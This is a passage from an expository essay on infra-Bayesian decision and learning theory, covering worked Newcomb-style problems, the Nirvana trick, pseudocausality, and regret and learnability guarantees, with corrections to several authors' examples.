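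The rule also applies to distributions that the evidence has refuted. Suppose the set included a third distribution, under which the light was impossible. Its scale falls to 0, but its offset still includes all the expected utility from the case without the light. With g = 1, this distribution gives every option a value of 1 and never lowers a minimum, so the agent can safely drop it, as the reader at the start of this section proposed. With g = 0, it gives every option a value of 0. The minimum is then 0 whether utility is 0 or 1, so the agent can't rescale the set. For values of g between 0 and 1, the refuted distribution caps the value of every option.

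The divisor d − c also matters when an agent learns which of several hypotheses to trust. An infra-Bayesian multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its d − c, where a Bayesian would use the probability the hypothesis gave to the observation. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. The first is the set with the desk and sofa distributions, and the second is a single distribution that gave the light a probability of 0.5. The second hypothesis's divisor is 0.5 whatever g is. With g = 0, the first hypothesis's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. With g = 1, the same observation raises it from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62.

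### Kirchner's lost phone

The phone example comes from *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, by the blogger Jan Kirchner, but the probabilities here are new. Kirchner represents two beliefs about where the phone is with two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves, and plots how the update changes them after a red light blinks. This was useful, since another forum reader had wondered how the update would treat three Gaussians over the position of a train, and had asked for a worked example.

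Kirchner begins with g = 0. Both curves move towards the light, and the better predictor's curve ends up taller. This is correct, except for a slip in the wording that makes the scaling proportional to how unlikely, rather than how likely, each belief made the evidence. Kirchner also rightly observes that the heights record which guess was more accurate. But the post includes no calculation of what the agent would do. With numbers like those above, the shorter curve determines where the agent searches, whereas a reader will naturally assume that the taller curve has more influence, as it would for a Bayesian.

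The larger error is in the explanation of g = 1. Kirchner describes g as how much the agent cares about what happens in regions that the evidence has made unlikely, and justifies setting it to 1 by saying that a mistake would be really bad, because the light might belong to someone else asleep in the room. But g is the utility that the agent would get in those regions. Setting it to 1 means that everything there would have gone as well as possible, so if the danger is in those regions, g should be close to 0.

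Kirchner then spreads the offset over the possible positions of the phone and adds it to each curve. The poor predictor's curve is soon "taking off", and Kirchner concludes that the agent never gives up the alternative location and will restart its search at the slightest sign of trouble. But the offset is a fixed amount that the agent counts under a given distribution wherever it searches, not probability mass with a location in the room. Murphy tends not to choose the sofa distribution because of its offset of 0.75.

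More observations make the mistake easier to see. Suppose the light has four chances to blink, and under each distribution the blinks are independent, with the same probabilities as before. After three blinks with g = 1, the sofa distribution's scale is 0.25³, or about 0.016, and its offset is about 0.984. Every search then has a value of nearly 1 under this distribution, which has almost no effect on the choice. If the light fails to blink the fourth time, the scale rises to 0.0625 and the offset falls to 0.9375. The missed blink cancels one of the earlier ones, just as it would for a Bayesian, and the agent doesn't start from scratch.

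With g = 0, three blinks leave the desk distribution with a scale of 64 and the sofa distribution with a scale of 1. Murphy has even more reason to use the sofa distribution, so the agent still searches the sofa. Kirchner's description of an agent that clings to a poorly supported alternative is therefore closer to the g = 0 case.

Kirchner's formulas take a minimum, so the numbers in them are utilities. The account would make more sense if they were losses. A value of 1 on the excluded branches would then be the worst possible result, and Murphy would choose the distribution with the highest expected loss. Before rescaling, an option with an expected loss of 0.5 under both distributions would have a total of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 under the desk distribution and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 under the sofa distribution, so the poor predictor, the sofa distribution, would indeed set the worst case.

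The forum version of *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* also has a footnote, missing from the version on Kirchner's blog, that wrongly says the divisors for g = 0 and g = 1 are equal in this example. For g = 0, the divisor is the lowest probability that any distribution gave to the observation. For g = 1, it is 1 minus the lowest probability of not making the observation, which is the highest probability of making it. With the numbers above, the divisors are 0.2 and 0.8. They would be equal only if all the distributions gave the observation the same probability.

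Kirchner points out in the main text that both curves share the divisor, so it makes little difference. This is true for an agent with only one hypothesis, since dividing every value by the same wrong positive number leaves their order unchanged. But a wrong divisor would distort the weights that an agent with several hypotheses assigns to them. It could also distort the plot, since dividing by 0.2 when g = 1 would give the sofa distribution an offset of 3, four times the correct 0.75.

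Several of Kirchner's simplifications are sound, and the post acknowledges them. A proper infradistribution would also contain mixtures of the two curves and the points added by completion, but the post is right that following the two original curves is enough. The update rule turns a mixture of two a-measures into the same mixture of their updated versions, so no new corners appear. Kirchner also correctly lets L take values between 0 and 1, because a blinking light is more likely for some positions of the phone than for others but doesn't rule any out.

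Kirchner calls the post a best guess and admits to not understanding part of Kosoy and Appel's motivation after reading it at least twice. Kirchner also doubts whether such a cautious strategy would be productive, but that caution comes from misreading g.

One commenter felt more confused after a first reading than before, and could see only an unclear analogy connecting g to the distributions and update rules. Kirchner agreed that the post was unclear and too "hand-wavy", and hoped to edit it. The commenter had found the weak point, but the exchange didn't establish what g means. To repair the example, the post could define g as the utility on the excluded branches and plot the value that each distribution gives to each place the agent might search.

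## Do the Newcomb examples show what they are said to show?

Kosoy makes strong claims about problems in which something predicts the agent: she told Filan that the theory solves them, and in episode 14 of AXRP she describes the agent's behaviour as more or less equivalent to functional decision theory. Under functional decision theory, an agent acts as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including inside a predictor. Larsen's 2022 introduction works through two versions of Newcomb's problem with numbers small enough for a reader to check.

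### The opaque box

Box A holds $1. A predictor called Omega has put $100 in box B if it expected the agent to take only box B, and has otherwise left box B empty. The agent can't see into box B, and may take either box B alone or both boxes. These are the payoffs in dollars, including the cases where Omega is wrong:

| | Omega expected one box (B full) | Omega expected both (B empty) | Worst case |
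|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Take both | 101 | 1 | 1 |

Taking both boxes earns a dollar more in either column, so it also has the better worst case. An agent following only the maximin rule would therefore take both. Aryal and colleagues, whose 2026 program includes a simulation of the problem, describe the dilemma as a conflict between this dominance argument and the principle of maximizing expected utility.

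Larsen assumes that Omega is always right and builds this in with the Nirvana trick, which replaces the payoff for each wrong prediction with infinite utility:

| | Omega expected one box | Omega expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | 100 | ∞ | 100 |
| Take both | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The worst case is now $100 for taking only box B and $1 for taking both, so the agent takes only B. The agent would make the same choice if the payoff for a false prediction were just $2 instead of infinite, because the worst cases would then be $2 and $1.

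### When the agent can see the money

In Larsen's other example, both boxes are transparent. Omega puts $100 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only B if it saw that B was full. A policy now has to specify what the agent does when B is empty and when B is full, so there are four policies and four possible predictions. Under one, the selective policy, the agent takes both boxes if B is empty and only B if B is full. Under another, the contrary policy, the agent does the reverse.

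| Agent's policy | Predicted: always one (B full) | Predicted: selective (B full) | Predicted: contrary (B empty) | Predicted: always both (B empty) | Worst case | Payoff if Omega is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | 100 | 100 | 0 | ∞ | 0 | 100 |
| Selective | 100 | 100 | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Contrary | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Always both | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a perfect predictor, the selective policy earns $100 and always taking both boxes earns $1. But the maximin rule gives each policy a value of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better one.

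The problem is in the selective policy's row. Suppose Murphy picks the environment in which Omega expects the agent always to take both boxes. Box B is then empty, and the selective agent takes both, as Omega expected. Taking only B from a full pair would prove Omega wrong and send the agent to Nirvana, but the agent never sees a full pair. Omega's prediction is false, but nothing the agent does in this environment contradicts it, so Murphy can hold the agent to $1.

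Larsen explains this correctly, except that he says the contrary policy would guarantee $100. That policy earns nothing, and he presumably meant the selective policy.

His explanation is that the problem violates pseudocausality, since an agent that always takes both boxes has zero probability of seeing box B full, yet box B is empty because of what the agent would do if it saw the box full.

Transparent boxes and a perfect predictor don't always cause this failure. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* includes a version in which Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. With Larsen's payoffs, the contrary policy is best in this version. An agent following it would take only box B if B were empty, so Omega fills B, and the agent then takes both boxes for $101. The maximin rule selects this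 policy because its worst case is $101, compared with $100 for always taking one box and $1 for the other two policies.

Appel gives a rule of thumb for telling such cases apart in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a technical post in the original series. A perfect predictor causes no difficulty when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it. It does cause difficulty when the agent has to make a good situation slightly worse to make it possible, because a false prediction then locks the agent out of that situation. In Larsen's version, the agent has to leave $1 behind when box B is full, or box B won't be full.

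### A predictor that makes mistakes

Larsen's remedy is to give Omega a small probability e of making a mistake, so that it sometimes fills box B when it should leave it empty, or leaves it empty when it should fill it. The agent still goes to Nirvana only if it departs from the policy built into the environment, so Omega's mistakes don't send it there.

Box B can now be full or empty under every prediction. Any two different policies disagree in at least one of those situations, so whenever the built-in policy differs from the agent's own there is some chance of an infinite payoff. Murphy has to use the agent's real policy. The selective policy then earns 100 with probability 1 − e and 1 with probability e, and the others follow in the same way:

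| Policy | Expected payoff | e = 0.01 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | 100 − 100e | 99 | 60 |
| Selective | 100 − 99e | 99.01 | 60.4 |
| Contrary | 101e | 1.01 | 40.4 |
| Always both | 1 + 100e | 2 | 41 |

The selective policy beats always taking both when 100 − 99e is greater than 1 + 100e, that is, when e is below 99/199, or about 0.497. It also beats the other two policies throughout that range. Larsen assumes that e is at most 0.01, which is enough for the result but about fifty times stricter than necessary, since a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss would do. The 0.01 limit may come from Appel, who also uses it and remarks that the exact value isn't important.

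Whether e is zero does matter. A selective agent facing the false prediction "always both" has an infinite expected payoff at e = 0.01 and at every smaller positive value, but a payoff of only $1 at e = 0. An agent that knows only that the error rate is between 0 and 0.01 therefore has the old problem again, because Murphy can choose the environment in which Omega never errs.

Appel offers two ways around this. The agent can treat exposure of a false prediction as possible even when its probability is zero, which is enough to make Murphy avoid it. Or the agent can do without Nirvana and work directly from a list of what happens under each policy. The list for Larsen's problem is the last column of the large table, and applying the maximin rule to it gives a policy that earns $100. So Larsen's claim that infra-Bayesianism fails on this problem is too broad. His objection holds only against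 the attempt to represent the problem as a set of environments that respond only to the agent's actions.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Shimi's introduction explains how these representations are related. A causal hypothesis is equivalent to a set of ordinary environments, which respond to what the agent does, not to what it would have done in other situations. A causal hypothesis may include Nirvana, while pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses leave it out and specify, for each policy, which distributions over histories Murphy may choose.

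If a pseudocausal hypothesis allows a distribution under one policy, and every history with positive probability in that distribution is also consistent with a second policy, then it must allow the distribution under the second policy too. An acausal hypothesis need not meet this condition.

The opaque version of Newcomb's problem does meet the condition, because each policy has only one possible history and neither history is consistent with the other policy. One-boxing gives "take B, get $100", and two-boxing gives "take both, get $1". In Larsen's transparent version, an agent that always takes both gets the history "B is empty, take both, get $1". This history is also consistent with the selective policy, but a perfect predictor never lets it happen to an agent with that policy, so the hypothesis is acausal.

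Shimi was at first confused about why the transparent Newcomb problem becomes pseudocausal when the predictor makes mistakes, since the environment still depends on the policy. He correctly explains that box B is sometimes full and sometimes empty under every policy, so any difference between two policies appears in some possible history.

His account of the perfect predictor mistakenly reverses which agent gets the full box. He writes that Omega will always fill the box for an agent that would take both on seeing it full, and so he assigns the empty box to the selective policy. In fact, Omega leaves the box empty for the agent that always takes both and fills it for the selective agent. The conclusion that the condition fails is still right.

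Shimi also states the condition backwards at one point. He applies it to policies that produce only histories to which the distribution gives positive probability. The selective policy can also produce a history with a full box, which has probability zero under this distribution, so on his wording the condition wouldn't apply to that policy and this violation would go unnoticed. His next sentence, about distributions that involve only histories on which two policies agree, gives the right idea.

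Shimi considers the theorem connecting causal and pseudocausal hypotheses to be perhaps the most important philosophically. Appel proves that adding Nirvana in the right places turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and that removing it again restores the original. Removing Nirvana from any causal hypothesis leaves a pseudocausal one.

In the table for the opaque problem, deleting the infinite entries leaves 100 for taking only B and 1 for taking both, which matches the problem's rules. Deleting the infinite entries from the transparent table leaves the selective policy with both 100 and 1, although the rules allow only 100. Translating the problem into environments has added the outcome of 1, and Murphy chooses it.

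Gelb and Appel state the condition slightly differently. Gelb calls a problem pseudocausal if at least one optimal policy can't be confused with a worse one in this way. The version in which Omega looks at what the agent would do with an empty box passes Gelb's test but fails Appel's, because the history "B is full, take only B" is consistent with the selective policy but never happens to a selective agent. The maximin rule solves this version, so Gelb's condition is the better guide to whether the agent will choose well.

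### Is it evidential decision theory in disguise?

An evidential decision theorist chooses the action with the best expected result given that they take it. In Newcomb's problem, they take only box B, because doing so is strong evidence that it is full. A causal decision theorist counts only what the action causes, and so takes both boxes. A commenter under Larsen's post said that Larsen's procedure looked just like evidential decision theory with zero credence in the worlds where Omega is wrong.

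Larsen agreed that this is true of Newcomb's problem, and the numbers bear it out. Such a person would compare 100 with 1, as the agent does after the Nirvana trick. He replied that the two come apart in counterfactual mugging. With the earlier stakes of $10 on tails and $100 on heads, the expected payoffs under the Nirvana trick are:

| | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
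|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 | ∞ | 45 |
| Refuse on tails | ∞ | 0 | 0 |

Whenever the coin lands tails, the agent's action exposes either kind of false prediction, so the problem is pseudocausal. The infra-Bayesian agent plans to pay and still pays after seeing tails. The environment in which the predictor expects payment now has an offset of 50, half of the $100 that the agent would have received on heads. In that environment, paying is worth 50 − 5 = 45 and refusing has infinite value. In the other environment, refusing is worth 0 and paying has infinite value. Murphy chooses the worse environment for each action, so paying is worth 45 and refusing 0, as before. An evidential decision theorist who has seen tails compares losing $10 with losing nothing, and refuses.

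This answers the commenter, but it shows little about worst-case reasoning. The two agents differ because one still counts the heads branch after seeing tails. An evidential decision theorist who picked a policy before the toss would compare 45 with 0 and choose to pay. Another commenter asked why one shouldn't just combine ordinary Bayesianism with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best at the start. For these toy problems there seems to be no reason not to. Appel proves that when the agent is sure which policy-dependent environment it faces, the maximin rule and updateless decision theory select exactly the same policies.

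Gelb also works through XOR blackmail, which shows the contrast with evidential decision theory more clearly. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the owner will pay, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay.

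An evidential reasoner who has received the letter will pay, because paying means that there are no termites and a loss of $1,000, while refusing means a loss of $1 million. But an owner with a policy of paying gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An owner with a policy of refusing expects to lose only the $10,000 from termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, because a false prediction of either policy has some chance of being exposed when the letter arrives.

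| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | Take both | Take only B | Take only B |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

The infra-Bayesian column has the best policy in each row. Functional decision theory also gives the best policy in all three. Gelb presents infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory that a programmer could build into a learning agent.

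### Infinite utility, or no loss at all

Another reader argued that the Nirvana trick only reproduces what the modeller has already assumed. The reader asked why, if we want to ignore the cases where Omega is wrong, we don't cross them out by hand instead of giving them infinite value so that Murphy ignores them. This complaint is fair for the opaque box, where the modeller supplies the assumption that Omega is accurate and, by Appel's theorem, the two methods are equivalent. They differ in the transparent version, where crossing out every false prediction would leave the selective policy with $100, whereas the Nirvana trick leaves it with a worst case of $1.

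Matolcsi was uneasy about the trick too. His non-technical explanation describes a version with losses, in which the agent's hypotheses include a law that wipes out all its losses forever if it takes only box B and finds it empty. He calls this "kind of hacky", though less so in a framework that uses measures instead of probability distributions. A reader asked why measures would help, and why wiping out losses was any less contrived than infinite utility.

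Gelb's course answers this by letting the probabilities of all possible histories add up to less than 1 and interpreting the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. When the agent does something that contradicts the prediction, that branch stops and contributes no loss, so Murphy, who maximizes loss, avoids it. This needs no Nirvana state and no infinite numbers. Appel later found that the Nirvana trick follows from the most obvious way of turning a description of the whole world into a hypothesis about what the agent will experience.

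With transparent boxes and an error rate of 0.01, the change brings back the tie that the noise was meant to break. If losses run from 0 for the best payoff, $101, to 1 for nothing, then wiping out the loss is equivalent to paying the agent $101. That is enough for the opaque box. With transparent boxes, however, a selective agent that faces the false prediction "always both" expects 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2, the same as an agent that really does always take both.

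Any payoff above $101 for a contradiction would break it, but Murphy would still prefer the false prediction if the payoff were below $9,802. With an error rate of 0.001, that threshold rises to $98,902. This is why Appel warns that a finite reward works only if the agent has a reasonable chance of exposing a false prediction before too long.

Repeating the game solves the problem without such large payoffs, because a contradiction in any round cancels the losses from every round. If Murphy uses the false prediction against a selective agent every time, the probability of no contradiction is 0.99 after one round, about 0.37 after 100 rounds and less than 0.01 after 500. Murphy does better by using it only sometimes, but over 1,000 rounds even the best mix gives an average loss of about 0.04, compared with 0.98 for always taking both boxes. Larsen's result for a noisy predictor therefore holds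 in a single game with infinite utility, but only over many games in Gelb's version.

### Learning the game

Matolcsi, who says that this part of the theory wasn't his research area, thinks the strongest point in its favour is that the agent doesn't have to know the rules of Newcomb's game in advance. The agent occasionally takes only box B to see what happens. In an ordinary world, where the contents don't depend on its choice, it soon learns to take both boxes. If it is playing against Omega, it notices that box B is full whenever it takes only that box, and comes to rely on the law that explains this.

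But an ordinary reinforcement learner can do this too, as Kosoy acknowledged in her reply to the reader who objected to the Nirvana trick. Taking only B earns $100 on average and taking both earns $1, so trial and error is enough. Repeated counterfactual mugging is harder. Paying costs $10 and refusing costs nothing, so a learner that judges each action by the reward that follows it will learn to refuse, and will average $0 a game instead of $45. It could discover the better policy by trying each whole policy for a long time and comparing the totals, but Kosoy considers this beside the point, because an agent should be able to exploit regularities in the world without testing every policy blindly.

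Appel acknowledges that the solutions to these decision problems are, "in a sense", cheating, because they assume that the agent already has the right hypothesis. Appel finds it much more interesting to ask whether an agent with a broad prior could learn that hypothesis.

Kosoy also uses learning to defend the exclusion of Larsen's transparent problem. When an agent sees something that a hypothesis rules out, it has to drop that hypothesis and rely on the others. But to solve the problem with a perfect predictor, it would have to keep using the hypothesis to choose its action after an observation the hypothesis rules out. She therefore leans towards treating pseudocausality as part of what makes a decision problem fair, as Larsen does. The reader replied that they expected more from a learning agent, and Kosoy answered that there was probably an impossibility theorem to be found. She added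 that a physicalist agent, which locates itself within a description of the world, would take only the full box in a repeated version of this problem.

The argument is a good explanation of why such problems are hard to learn, but it is less convincing as a reason to call them unfair. If Omega made one mistake in a million games, the problem would be pseudocausal and the agent ought to leave the extra dollar. It is hard to see why removing that one mistake should make it acceptable to get $1 instead of $100.

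## What is a learning agent guaranteed?

Matolcsi uses a prediction game to show what low regret does and doesn't guarantee. An agent tries to guess each bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s before it appears. The sequence has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so the sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. In the long run about 61% of the bits are 1 (the exact share is 6/π²).

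The agent's hypotheses are finite-state machines, which have a limited number of states and may use chance to move between them. None of these machines generates the sequence. A machine that doesn't use chance eventually repeats itself, but the square-free numbers never settle into a repeating pattern. If they did, with period p, then adding p repeatedly to some square-free number would always give another square-free number. But for any prime q that doesn't divide p, adding p at most q² − 1 times gives a multiple of q², which isn't square-free.

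### A flaw that a classical learner can keep

Suppose we modify a classical learner that has low regret on every one of these machines, so that it guesses 0 at square-free positions and 1 at all others for as long as the bits so far match the square-free numbers. The modified learner gets every bit of the actual sequence wrong, even though it could have learned the simple pattern that every fourth bit is 0.

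The instruction barely worsens the agent's performance when one of its own hypotheses is true. Suppose a machine makes each bit 1 with probability 0.6, independently of the rest, so that the best policy is always to guess 1. An agent that guesses 1 except when it follows the instruction makes only about 0.43 extra mistakes on average over its whole life, because the bits soon stop matching the square-free numbers. A machine with more states can copy the sequence for longer, but its bits also stop matching eventually, and a fixed number of early mistakes matters less as the agent becomes more patient.

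Matolcsi concedes that there is no clear reason to expect a learner to have this flaw. The example shows only that low regret on the hypotheses doesn't rule out the flaw, and particular learners may do much better. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, he cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that gives weight to every computable sequence and favours the simple ones. If every even bit is 0, a normalized version of the method learns to predict this with near certainty, even if no computer could generate the odd bits. This is another exception to Kosoy's claim in episode 14 that a Bayesian agent will fail to learn the even bits. Matolcsi didn't know whether the result also holds when the even bits are 0 only 80% of the time.

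### One quarter or five eighths

An infra-Bayesian learner's hypotheses can include the law that every fourth bit is 0 and Murphy chooses the rest. This law needs only four states to keep count of the bits. Matolcsi reports a theorem by Kosoy that classes of finite-state laws are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

Suppose Murphy sees each guess before choosing the bit. He can then make every guess on a free bit wrong, so a policy can guarantee at most 1/4 correct guesses, by guessing 0 on every fourth bit. The square-free sequence obeys this law because no multiple of 4 is square-free, so Murphy could produce it. If a learner got fewer than 1/4 of this sequence right, it would have substantial regret against the law, which contradicts the assumption that it has learned the class. It must therefore get at least about 1/4 of the bits right.

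The guarantee is higher if Murphy can't see the learner's coin flips. A policy that guesses 0 on every fourth bit and tosses a coin for the others gets 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8 right on average, whatever Murphy does. By the same argument, the learner must get at least about 5/8 right on the square-free sequence.

Matolcsi writes that the learner might still guess 1 every time. It would be right about 0.61 of the time, which is more than 1/4 but less than 5/8, so his statement is correct only if Murphy sees the guesses. The learner could also have more detailed laws, which fix the multiples of 9, 25 and so on:

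| Positions that the law fixes at 0 | Share of bits fixed | Guarantee if Murphy sees the guesses | Guarantee if the coin is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Limit as more squares are added | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.696 |

If Murphy sees the guesses, no law in this series rules out always guessing 1.

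Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with the result, and would have preferred a proof that the agent learns to guess every fourth bit correctly. Kosoy replied that we shouldn't expect this, because a wrong guess on one bit might make other bits easier to guess. For example, if deliberately guessing every fourth bit wrong made the other three predictable, the agent could get 3/4 of the bits right that way. The law doesn't restrict how Murphy chooses the free bits, so it doesn't rule out such a connection. Matolcsi accepted that overall success may be what matters.

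### How detailed must the laws be?

A second game in Matolcsi's longer post shows how much can depend on the choice of laws. The agent loses 10 each time it sees a 1. It also loses 1 each time it takes action Y, but nothing for action X. Its actions don't affect the bits, so it should always take X. Suppose it has a flaw that makes it take Y for as long as the bits match the square-free numbers.

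If the law fixes only every fourth bit, Murphy can show a 1 on all the others, and the agent loses an average of 7.5 a turn. If Murphy instead shows the square-free sequence and triggers the flaw, the agent loses only about 6.08 + 1 = 7.08. Murphy therefore has no reason to trigger the flaw, so the agent's regret against this law can be low despite the flaw.

If the law also fixes every ninth bit, as Matolcsi's does, Murphy can show a 1 on only two thirds of the bits, for an average loss of 6.67. Triggering the flaw now gives the agent a higher loss than that, so an agent that has learned this law can't have the flaw. The guarantee therefore depends on the agent having a law that explains most of what goes well in its environment.

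One suggestion was to add laws that limit the average harm from events the agent can't model. Matolcsi objected that the average needs a time frame. A law that requires at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns fails in a world where runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer. Tying the law to the agent's patience causes a different problem. Under one such law, a stove can burn the agent for only half its expected lifespan, after which it turns things to gold. An agent that expects to live for 1,000 turns would need 500 burns to test this. A more patient agent would need proportionately more, so the test would still take half its expected lifespan.

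Even the best policy for a given prior can go wrong in a world that none of the hypotheses describes. Matolcsi imagines an environment that promises the agent, in Morse code, a long run of good observations if it keeps taking action Y for a while. Each promise turns out to be false and is followed by a promise of a longer run. If the prior favours hypotheses in which such messages are true, and hardly any other hypotheses predict Morse code, the agent keeps complying. Matolcsi estimates that it does so for about 18% of its expected lifespan, although elsewhere he describes this as most of its life. An infra-Bayesian with a similar prior over laws can make the same mistake.

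Kosoy was more hopeful about finding a good prior. She argued that a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost works, and is intractable only because some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. She also took deep learning's success across many subjects as evidence that simple algorithms can learn from a very broad range of hypotheses. These arguments are reasons to look for such a prior, but none of the guarantees so far depends on having found one.

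### Gelb's case against Bob

Gelb's course, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, develops the definitions behind these arguments. Its first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), motivates the definitions with a bet. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega asks one of the questions, and the other player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is good at predicting both the answers and the bets.

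Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer. As with the rain tickets, he always gives one side of the bet at least an even chance. To Bob that side is worth at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, so he always bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong, so he can expect 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475 a round.

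Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that allows Omega to choose the question in any way. For every way of betting, the set contains a distribution under which the expected payoff is negative. Declining pays zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, which normally means a set of bets certain to lose money. Bob can win a single round, but over 100 rounds he loses $47.50 on average and almost never comes out ahead. A Bayesian could also escape by using a model in which Omega's question depends on how he would bet. Gelb acknowledges this but considers it an odd causal structure to believe in. A hidden coin makes a difference here too, because a player who tosses a coin that Omega can't predict is right half the time whichever question comes up, and earns $0.05 a round by betting.

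Gelb also argues that no agent can have a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent itself. A reader replied that a hypothesis can be infeasible to compute and still easy to learn. Suppose one hypothesis labels every network with the size of its largest fully linked group of points, and another labels it with the size of its largest group with no links. Both labels are very hard to compute for large networks. But the agent can tell the two hypotheses apart by asking for the label of a fully linked network of 10 points, which is 10 under the first and 1 under the second. Kosoy agreed, but thought such cases were rare outside contrived examples. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that was feasible to learn and also contained an exact description of the universe.

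### Regret and learnability, defined

The second part of the course summarizes ordinary reinforcement learning, with a bird that chooses between three levers. They deliver seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and the bird loses 1 whenever it gets none. Gelb adds up the losses ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on with a discount γ between 0 and 1:

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …).

The factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. A value of γ close to 1 describes a patient agent, whose effective lifespan is about 1/(1 − γ) turns. In this notation, the regret of a policy π in an environment μ is

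Reg(π, μ) = E[L under π in μ] − min over π′ of E[L under π′ in μ].

A bird that always picks the second lever has an expected loss of 0.5. The lowest possible expected loss is 0.1, so the bird's regret is 0.4.

A class of environments is learnable if there is a policy for each γ such that regret in every environment of the class tends to zero as γ approaches 1. Even a class of two environments can fail to be learnable. Suppose that in the first, going left on the first turn leads to heaven for ever and going right leads to hell, and that in the second the reverse is true. An agent that goes left with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of them, however close γ is to 1. Learning theorists call such an irreversible mistake a trap. Matolcsi points out that the real world is full of traps, most notably death, and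 that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do about them.

The third part replaces environments with laws. Gelb writes Λ(π) for the credal set that a law Λ allows under policy π, so the worst-case expected loss is

E_Λ(π) = max { E_P[L] : P in Λ(π) }.

Regret against the law is then

Reg(π, Λ) = E_Λ(π) − min over π′ of E_Λ(π′).

Learnability means the same as before, with laws in place of environments. Gelb defines the infra-regret as the average of these regrets, weighted by the agent's prior over laws.

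A small example with two levers illustrates these definitions. Lever two fails with probability 0.5 under both laws. Murphy picks lever one's probability of failure on each turn, between 0.2 and 0.4 under law A and between 0.6 and 0.8 under law B. The lowest loss a policy can guarantee is 0.4 under A, by choosing lever one, and 0.5 under B, by choosing lever two.

| Policy | Regret against A | Regret against B | Infra-regret with equal weights |
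|---|---|---|---|
| Always lever one | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Always lever two | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Neither policy learns, because each has a regret against one of the laws that stays the same for every γ. An agent could instead try lever one 100 times, keep it if it failed fewer than 50 times, and otherwise switch to lever two for good. With γ = 0.9999, the trial accounts for about 1% of the discounted total, and the agent ends up with the wrong lever less than 3% of the time, whatever Murphy does. Its regret is below 0.01 against either law. If the trial lengthens in proportion to the square root of the effective lifespan, both regrets tend to zero as γ approaches 1, so these two laws form a learnable class.

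Gelb's main theorem in this part concerns a learnable class of laws that can be listed one by one, with a prior that gives each law some weight. Policies learn the class if they minimize the average, weighted by the prior, of each law's worst-case expected loss. Regret against any single law is at most the infra-regret divided by that law's weight, so with an infra-regret of 0.001, the regret against a law with weight 0.01 could still be as high as 0.1.

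### Corrections and a rejected alternative

Readers found several mistakes in the second part. The formula for total loss let each loss depend only on the latest observation, although an earlier definition let it depend on the whole history. The formula for the probability of a history gave numbers that didn't add up to 1. The text also derived the total-variation distance between distributions from ordinary straight-line distance, but it is half the sum of the absolute differences. With three outcomes, (1, 0, 0) has a total-variation distance of 1 from both (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), but the straight-line distances are about 1.41 and 1.22. The proof that relies on this still holds, because it depends only on which sequences of distributions converge, and the same sequences converge under both distances.

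A reader questioned the third part's technical description of the set of policies. Two complete rulebooks count as the same policy if they differ only in situations the agent never reaches, so the set of policies is a quotient of the set of rulebooks, not a subset as the text had said. Another objection, about open sets, was mistaken.

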